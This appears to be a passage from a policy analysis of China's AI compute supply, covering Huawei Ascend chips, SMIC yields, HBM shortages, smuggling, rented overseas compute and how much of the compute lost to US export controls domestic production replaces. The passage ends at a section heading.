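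SMIC gets around the limit by splitting one dense pattern into several sparser ones. For each of these, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, exposes and develops the material, and then etches the wafer. Each pattern has to line up with the others to within a few nanometers. If ten layers of a chip need four passes each instead of one, SMIC adds 30 passes. If each extra pass ruins 1 percent of the dies, 74 percent survive all 30. The extra passes also occupy machines that could have been processing other wafers.

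*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields below 50 percent for SMIC's 7 nm process, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Yield depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−δA), where δ is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the die's area in square millimeters. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70 percent yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would have a 12 percent yield on an 800 mm² die.

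This explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, the smaller size raises the yield from about 18 to 35 percent. A wafer also fits about 143 of the smaller dies, compared with 80 of the larger ones, so SMIC gets about 50 good dies per wafer instead of 14. Although each 950 has less processing power than a 910C, Huawei gets more than twice as much compute per wafer. Real yields may be higher because designers can switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest.

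At 25 chips per wafer, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would need 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to increase capacity fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. Even at 20,000 wafers a month, the Ascend 950s would use only a quarter of capacity.

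Dies therefore seem to be less scarce than HBM, but not everyone agrees. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* points to SMIC's trouble ramping up 7 nm production. SMIC also has to make phone processors and AI chips for other designers. J.P. Morgan expects it to produce 300,000 to 350,000 large chips for Cambricon in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. The bank's analysts think a wafer takes about six months to become a finished chip and packaging takes two more, so a production line that opens in June would add almost nothing to that year's output.

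Past production also makes SMIC look more capable than it was, because Huawei relied on dies made by TSMC through 2024 and 2025. Huawei used shell companies to get more than 2.9 million of these Ascend dies, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its foreign dies in 2026.

### Chinese lithography machines

Chinese lithography machines would matter most if the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling or servicing its machines in China. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* identifies the main Chinese producer as Shanghai Aishengna, which two state-owned shareholders set up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan. The company has absorbed teams from China's leading lithography developers, including one with links to Huawei. It planned to build about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and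 20 in 2027.

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered the first five immersion lithography machines by the end of July 2026 and that chip factories were testing them for 28 nm production. An immersion machine can print a 28 nm pattern in one exposure, but a 7 nm chip requires several, so a machine accurate enough for 28 nm may not be accurate enough for 7 nm. The Ukrainian report *Конкурент ASML* (bin.ua) adds that some critical parts still come from Japan and that testing for volume production could take many months.

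ASML planned to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and increase its capacity by 30 percent in 2027. Aishengna's planned output is about 4 percent of ASML's in the first year and 12 percent in the second, if its machines work as well, which they don't yet. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Chinese immersion machines to reach commercial use in the mid-2030s. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 for a viable machine that can make 7 nm chips. Chinese machines could enter use earlier than both dates, because factories that have lost ASML's help would have to accept bad ones.

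China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarizes a Reuters report on a prototype in Shenzhen that a team including former ASML engineers completed in early 2025. Ding Xuexiang leads the project for the Party's science commission, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The engineers took parts from older machines, some of them bought at auction. Chinese mirrors are still less accurate than those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

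The light source is another obstacle. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt source that it said had 90 percent Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it is three to five years from mass production. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts, according to the Russian report *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). With 15 watts instead of 300, each exposure takes roughly 20 times as long, so the machine would process far too few wafers to pay for itself. Langdao Silex is also working on a more powerful source, but has only demonstrated that the principle works.

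A prototype that prints one good chip in 2028 or 2030 would still be years from mass production. ASML delivered its first EUV test machines to research centers in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV only around 2019. China already knows that the design works, but it lacks ASML's suppliers. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, says that state-backed projects face pressure to show results and that publicity helps them attract funding.

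### The memory shortage

To make an HBM stack, a manufacturer thins ordinary DRAM dies, drills tiny vertical channels through them, fills the channels with metal and bonds eight or more dies together. One bad layer or connection can ruin the stack. CXMT's yield for HBM3E, its newest type of HBM, is 20 to 30 percent. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, CXMT would be succeeding with about 84 percent of layers, compared with 96 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT could therefore multiply its output from the same number of wafers by making fewer mistakes on each layer.

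Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* relays a report that CXMT had started risk production of HBM3E by September 2026. In risk production, a manufacturer makes early batches at its own expense before customers have approved the product. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from late October, says CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous-generation HBM3.

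Huawei has been selling the 950DT with its own brand of HBM but hasn't disclosed who makes the memory. It could come from CXMT, XMC or smugglers, and Epoch AI's estimate includes all three. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. If that is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 is probably too high. Without any of those chips, Huawei's total would fall to about 1.26 million.

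Prices also suggest that memory is scarce. Smuggled HBM can cost several times the normal price, and Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight component supplies. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

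### How Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei sells each new Ascend chip in two versions. The PR version is for reading a user's prompt, when the chip does many calculations on each piece of data it fetches. The DT version has faster memory, which helps with training and with writing the answer. To write each word or part of a word, the chip has to read much of the model from memory again. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI. A petaflops is a thousand trillion operations per second, measured here on 4-bit numbers.

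| Chip | Release | Petaflops (4-bit) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | late 2027 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | about 280 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 35 | 288 | 19–22 |

Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the processing power of Huawei's 950DT but only twice its memory bandwidth, so Huawei's disadvantage is smaller on tasks limited by memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 times the 950DT's processing power, so the gap is growing even though Huawei plans to double performance with every generation.

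The 960DT is supposed to reach 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers in 2027. Without the shortcut of skipping zeros, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and its H200 both reach about 2 petaflops. Tom's Hardware compares the 960DT with an H200 figure of 4 petaflops, which includes that shortcut. The 960DT would thus match the processing power of a chip about five years older, and its memory would be much faster.

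SMIC's process accounts for part of the gap. Epoch AI gives its density as 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half that of the TSMC process used for Rubin. SMIC's next process will be only about 20 percent denser, so most of Huawei's planned improvements have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both use more wafer area per chip, and a package with more parts can fail in more ways. Chinese companies do have decades of experience with packaging.

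Huawei also plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and won't use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. Both dies in a stack must be good, so if Huawei couldn't test them before bonding, only about 1 percent of stacks would be usable at the 12 percent yield in Epoch AI's example. Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits in 2028.

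The 910C also needs about twice as much electricity as Nvidia's B200 for the same work. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, but the B200 does three times as much 16-bit calculation.

### Making up for weak chips with large clusters

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 B200s. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Huawei uses more than five times as many chips to get about 1.8 times the processing power. Those chips also draw almost four times as much electricity, about 270 kilowatts compared with 72 kilowatts for the B200s, before counting the network.

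The newer SuperPods are much larger. Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 Ascend 950s at the end of 2026 and one with 15,488 Ascend 960s in late 2027. Nvidia connects the 72 chips in a rack, mostly with copper wires, so that all of them can send data at full speed at once. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so it puts 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPod. Data travelling between distant chips passes through several shared links, any of which can become congested. Each chip can send data into the network at the advertised 1 terabyte per second, but the data may arrive more slowly.

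How well Huawei's SuperPods make up for their weak chips by linking many of them together depends on the job. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which consist of many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each word. Huawei can spread these networks across a SuperPod, so that each chip has less to store and calculate. Most messages between the chips are then very short, so the limited speed of the links matters less. Other jobs move large amounts of data across the whole cluster, and chips sit idle while they wait for it. A system with thousands of optical connections also breaks down more often than a rack of 72 chips.

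Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to compare SuperPods with Nvidia's systems. SuperPods probably narrow the gap for some work, particularly running models, but don't close it.

### Training on Nvidia, running on Ascend

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia chips. In September 2026 The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training but used more domestic chips to run their models.

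Training is harder to move to new chips than running a finished model, because training requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. If one chip fails or falls behind, the others may have to wait or return to an earlier saved version of the model. A laboratory running a finished model can divide users' requests among many separate groups of chips, so a fault in one group interrupts only some requests. The laboratory also needs to adapt the finished model to the new chips only once, whereas researchers constantly try new designs and need software that supports all of them.

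Software is one of Nvidia's main advantages. Developers have been improving its CUDA software since 2007 and have fixed most of its faults. Blablová and Rahman describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. They found that developers had used Western chips to train more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024. The speech company iFlytek showed in January 2024 that a model can be trained on Chinese chips, but the runs Huawei has disclosed used only several thousand chips.

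This division of labor could weaken over time. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before the release of V4, which DeepSeek optimized for Ascend chips. Huawei learns about faults from customers like DeepSeek and can fix them in its software and next chips. If the labs had enough Nvidia chips for everything, they would have much less reason to tolerate these faults.

Ascend chips can help with training even if no laboratory trains on them, because a laboratory that uses them to run models for its users can free its Nvidia chips for training. This works only as long as the laboratory has Nvidia chips to free up, and it frees fewer of them if the laboratory has few users.

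### Forecasts to 2030

| Forecast | Huawei's output | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues, for 2026 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 2 million Chinese HBM stacks and no smuggling |
| Patel and colleagues, for 2026 | more than 5 million 910Cs | Enough HBM for every die |
| Epoch AI, for 2028 | about 1 million H100-equivalents | Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI, for 2028 | about 11 million H100-equivalents | Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM |
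| Epoch AI, for 2030 | 12–18 million H100-equivalents | Chinese memory makers expand very quickly |

In its lower forecast, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to grow roughly eightfold in two years, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Both the forecast and this starting figure leave out smuggled memory and chips without HBM. The figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 is measured on a different basis, so comparing it with the 2028 forecast would wrongly suggest stagnation.

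Chips without HBM could add a lot to the total. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's plans that it will keep making them, but the 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth, which suggests it may also use cheaper memory. If Huawei made 750,000 960PRs in 2028, they would add about 750,000 H100-equivalents. A range of 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents is therefore more sensible for that year than Epoch AI's estimate of 1 million, though it is still only 1 to 2 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

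Optimists tend to base their estimates on how many dies China can make, while sceptics focus on its supply of HBM. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, and Tom's Hardware reports a goal of half a million advanced wafers a month by 2030. The forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how quickly Chinese companies can turn DRAM wafers into working HBM stacks. Epoch AI uses estimates from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, all Chinese manufacturers together devote 600,000 wafers a month to HBM.

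The optimistic case requires an 18-fold increase in four years. CXMT has the money for a large expansion, and its yields have plenty of room to improve. But CXMT still profits more from using its wafers for ordinary DRAM, and other Chinese chip designers will compete with Huawei for the HBM it makes.

More HBM would also help Huawei less each year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's processing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. Even in the optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

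All the higher forecasts also assume that Chinese factories can keep buying and maintaining foreign machines. CXMT also needs lithography machines to make DRAM, and it would have to share the 20 that Aishengna plans for 2027 with SMIC and the foundry Hua Hong. If Congress passed the MATCH Act and the Netherlands and Japan complied, Chinese memory makers would find it very hard to expand 18-fold by 2030, however much the state spent.

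## Estimating China's total AI compute and how much of the loss is replaced

Chinese laboratories have more compute than a year of domestic chip production would give them, because they also use chips bought earlier, smuggled in or rented abroad. Analysts can estimate the total by adding up the chips from each source, or by working out how many chips China's AI services and training runs would need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used both methods in April 2026. Its two analysts worked independently, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

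### Counting chips and counting workloads

The supply count has four parts:

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

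The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The controls reduced the processing power of the chips China could buy. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which together have only as much processing power as 224,000 H100s, although this comparison understates how useful H20s are for running models.

The demand count starts from workloads:

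1. Running finished models for everyone who uses them keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so this work needs 431,000.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, that requires another 128,000.
4. The total of roughly 558,000 is a minimum. If only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, it has 2.8 million.

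The result depends largely on the last step, which divides by 20 percent. Dividing by 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and dividing by 30 percent would give 1.9 million. The second and third steps already allow for idle chips, so the last step may count some of them twice. Companies that pay far above the normal price for smuggled chips are also unlikely to leave four fifths of their own chips idle, although many chips may sit in data centers that leading companies don't want to use. The agreement between the two counts is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The supply count is the better one because nearly half of it rests on sales figures.

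### Chips owned and compute available

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would be 14 percent of a world total of about 20 million. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese customers own, and leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. ChinaTalk counts about 1.16 million from legal foreign purchases and Huawei, the sources that both estimates cover. That is 6 percent of the world total, close to Epoch AI's figure.

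Other measures give different shares again:

| China's share | What it measures | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just over 5% (Epoch AI) | Chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 | It leaves out smuggled chips, rented compute and smaller Chinese chipmakers |
| About 10% (Epoch AI) | Compute that has ended up in China since 2022 | It leaves out compute rented abroad |
| About 14% (ChinaTalk) | Compute Chinese companies can use | It depends on guesses about smuggling and rental |

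The 10 percent estimate for China comes from customs records and production data, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes. The same data put 72 percent in the United States, about seven times as much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15 percent and the United States 75 percent, but only of the performance of the large systems in its dataset. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes the often-quoted 16-fold American advantage to an Institute for Progress estimate that covers only training compute. These figures can all be right because they measure different things. The compute that Chinese laboratories can use matters more for judging what they can do than the compute they own.

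### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The first of its two methods starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege left legitimate supply chains or went missing. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each might sell, which gives about 700,000.

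Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This uncertainty accounts for much of the wide range in its estimate.

Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes more powerful chips. Their chip counts are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk. But Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia Blackwells, each with about 2.5 times the processing power of an H100.

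Trade statistics provide a partial check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the largest US indictment, servers worth $2.5 billion held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling, but it also leaves out chips smuggled by other routes. If the report about the Shanghai company Litong is also right, Litong alone helped bring in about half as many chips as Epoch AI attributes to all smugglers, which would make the upper half of Epoch AI's range more likely.

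Smuggling has therefore become a major source of compute. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that they made up about a third of all the compute in China by the end of 2025.

### Compute rented abroad

Cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that they don't seem to tell the US government either. ChinaTalk based its April estimate on tender documents and other reports about particular data centers, and added an allowance for rentals it had not found, which helps explain the estimate's wide range.

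ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the US restricted compute rental in November 2026, uses a new model to estimate that rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's supply, down from more than a third in the April estimate. The rented share rises to a third when only compute suitable for training the most advanced models is counted. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the American developer Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

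The April estimate for rented compute was probably too high. Data centers in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are likely Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents from January to October 2026. If rented compute had reached 1.2 million by November, it could have been only about 500,000 at the start of the year. That figure would reduce ChinaTalk's total for early 2026 from 2.8 million to about 2.3 million.

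In April ChinaTalk also mistakenly doubted that Chinese laboratories could use distant data centers for large training runs, citing delays in sending data. Chips in a training run mainly exchange data with others in the same data center, so it matters little whether the researchers are in Johor or Beijing. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The November article cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that finds signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories could only have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones.

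China's total AI compute grew quickly in 2026. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for the year. If ChinaTalk's 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million. A range of 4.5 to 6 million is reasonable for late 2026, but it could plausibly be off by a factor of two.

Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and China's total to reach 8.8 million. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the compute China has abroad. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

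### Why official exaflops don't settle the matter

China's AI compute reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper reporting from a Chinese computing conference. The numerical precision used to measure this figure is unspecified, as it is for Guizhou's total.

| If the official figure uses | H100 speed (petaflops) | 2,592 exaflops equal |
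| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit numbers, skipping zeros | 4 | 0.65 million H100s |
| 8-bit numbers | 2 | 1.3 million H100s |
| 16-bit numbers | 1 | 2.6 million H100s |
| ordinary 32-bit numbers | 0.067 | 39 million H100s |

The last row can't be right, since it is almost twice the world's total at the end of 2025. The 16-bit row is the most plausible. A reader of ChinaTalk cited a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, which would equal about 1.6 million H100s at 16-bit precision. That is close to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China at about that time.

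Older targets used a different numerical precision. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, gives the national target for all compute in 2025 as 300 exaflops with 32-bit numbers, and Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) gives 105 exaflops for AI compute. China seems to have exceeded the AI target 15-fold, but a change of units could explain the entire difference, because an H100 is also about 15 times faster with 16-bit numbers than with ordinary 32-bit ones.

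Even if the precision were settled, the official total would measure something different from the other estimates. It presumably leaves out data centers in Malaysia and includes old or idle chips, and officials don't say which chips count. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026. The official figure had already passed this by September, so the two probably use different definitions. Official exaflop figures are useful for tracking growth within one series, but not for comparing China with the United States.

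### The H200s that didn't arrive

According to a forecast published early in 2026, China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, not counting rented compute. A B300 has about 2.5 times the processing power of an H100, so this comes to about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Legally imported H200s would supply about 60 percent, or 480,000 chips, and Huawei chips made in China would supply about 25 percent. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign foundries had made illegally.

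Hardly any H200s had arrived by the summer, partly because Beijing itself had limited purchases. Many are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage gets worse. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) reports that Nvidia told investors in November that it was no longer shipping licensed products to China.

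The forecast also erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating Huawei. It gave Huawei a quarter of the 320,000 total, which is 80,000 B300-equivalents, or 200,000 H100-equivalents. A figure of 40,000 for Huawei doesn't fit the forecast, because it would be only an eighth of the total. Both figures are far below the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 40,000 is close to Epoch AI's smaller estimate for chips with Chinese HBM alone. A forecaster who expected HBM to limit Huawei strictly would have missed the 750,000 chips that Huawei designed to use other memory, and perhaps some of the chips that use its stockpile of foreign HBM.

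The two errors partly offset each other, but the forecast total was still too low. Domestic production by all Chinese chipmakers, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, is by itself more than the forecast for all sources combined.

### Calculating the offset share

The offset share is the fraction of the compute lost to export controls that domestic production replaces. For one year it is

offset share = (D − D₀) / (C − M)

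D is the compute in the AI chips that Chinese companies make, and D₀ is what they would have made without US restrictions on chip sales. C is the compute that Chinese companies would have bought from foreign suppliers without those restrictions, and M is what they could still import legally. D₀ matters because a Huawei chip that would have been made anyway doesn't replace any of the lost foreign compute.

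For 2026, M is close to zero. C, what China would have bought, is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe it, but shares of capital spending give a rough guide. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that five large American technology companies will spend $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese ones will spend $102 billion, or about 12 percent of the combined total. If Chinese companies had bought the same share of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship, they would have received about 2.7 million. Nvidia could not have increased production much at short notice, so other customers would have received fewer chips.

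The 12 percent figure could be too low or too high. Chinese companies might have spent much more if they could have bought the best chips, and reaching 20 percent would require them to nearly double their budgets. But Nvidia also sells to governments and smaller cloud companies that the projections leave out, so China's share of all spending may be nearer 8 percent.

| 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
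| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's share of Nvidia's output without controls | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Compute lost (million H100-equivalents) | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Domestic production (million H100-equivalents) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Part of it due to the controls | half | three quarters | all |
| Offset share | about 8% | about 30% | about 60% |

The low case leaves out the Huawei chips that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, because China can't repeat that production once the foreign memory is gone. The fractions in the fourth row are assumptions. Huawei was already making AI chips before the controls, but it would have sold fewer if customers could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

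The best single estimate for 2026 is that domestic production replaces about 30 percent of the loss. This is consistent with the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million is slightly more than the middle estimate of the loss. The real share may be lower, because H100-equivalents don't account for the weaknesses of Huawei's software. It could also be higher if some of the shortfall is Beijing's own choice. If Beijing had allowed in the 480,000 H200s in the forecast, the loss would have been about 2.2 million, and the same domestic production would have replaced 37 percent of it.

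Private companies that lost access to Nvidia would have bought some domestic chips without any state program, so the offset share does not measure what the state achieved.

Smuggling and rental probably replaced more of the loss than extra domestic production did. Smugglers supplied about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 if they brought in as much as Epoch AI estimates for 2025. New rental capacity in Johor and Batam added 700,000. Together they supplied about 1.2 million, compared with 0.8 million from domestic chips in the middle case. A quarter of the loss would remain. But if the rental rule stopped the growth in rental capacity that the Institute for Progress expected for 2027, China would lose access to another 1.8 million H100-equivalents, well over its entire chip production in 2026.

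According to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 and may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. This spending will replace the lost compute only if those suppliers can make more chips. Tencent expects to spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026, which suggests that the suppliers can't make enough.

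For the same reason, the domestic share of China's chip market is a misleading substitute for the offset share. Hindustan Times reports that the Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. If China makes 1 million chips and imports 1.5 million, the domestic share is 40 percent. If imports then fall to 100,000 and domestic production stays the same, the share rises to 91 percent, but the total supply of new chips falls by more than half.

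### Why concentration matters

A country's total compute doesn't show how large a model it can train. The compute for a training run is

training compute = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips working together, r is the operations each can do per second, u is the fraction of that speed they achieve, and t is the time in seconds. Suppose a country has 1 million H100s. Divided among 100 data centers, each with 10,000, they allow 100 separate runs. Over 90 days at 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, each run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. With all the chips in one place, a single run could use 100 times as much. Developers can link several data centers for one run, but the connections between them are much slower than those inside.

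China's AI chips are spread across many data centers. Strider and SCSP report that by mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers across all its regions. By September 2026, 52 centers had more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa. Ten thousand Ascend 910Cs have the computing power of fewer than 8,000 H100s.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is among China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it had 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026, using 170 megawatts. In a November report, Epoch AI put this at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Colossus 2 therefore has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025.

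Epoch AI measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove and inferred how much electricity the chips use. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Four buildings have cooling for 286 megawatts. The site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts) are of similar size, which supports the power estimate, but satellite images can't show whether the racks are full.

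Construction of Huawei's Horinger campus began in October 2023, and the first building opened by June 2025. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Another Huawei campus, in Wuhu, is supposed to reach about 151,000 by December 2027. Together, they would have only a quarter of Colossus 2's current compute. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

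Ownership also affects how much compute can go to one model. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the compute China could use. Google can decide how many of them to give to one model, while Chinese laboratories share a smaller total with cloud customers, local governments and each other.

Spreading chips out does less harm to other uses, such as serving users or testing ideas on small clusters. Some training methods also use much of their compute to generate practice answers, which separate data centers can do. But for the largest training runs, China's best options have been the big clusters in Johor, which the November rule targets.

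## Judging the East Data, West Computing network

Spreading AI chips across many data centers would be less of a disadvantage for China if a network could make the chips work together. The government now hopes to build such a network through East Data, West Computing, which it launched in February 2022 with the simpler aim of sending data from the crowded east to western regions with plenty of land, wind and sunshine.

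*广域长距离高性能传输技术研究与讨论* (梁, 杨 and colleagues, 2024) lists the project's eight national hubs. Three are in the east, around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The other five are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and Chengdu–Chongqing. The hubs contain ten data center clusters.

Power in Inner Mongolia costs computing centers less than half as much as power around Beijing or Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. One cluster there gets wind and solar power through its own line. The first phase has a capacity of 360 megawatts and can deliver more than 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 80 megawatts. That is less than half the power that Epoch AI estimates Huawei's Horinger data center uses. Wind and solar output also varies with the weather, so data centers that run around the clock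 still need the grid or storage.

### Which work can move west

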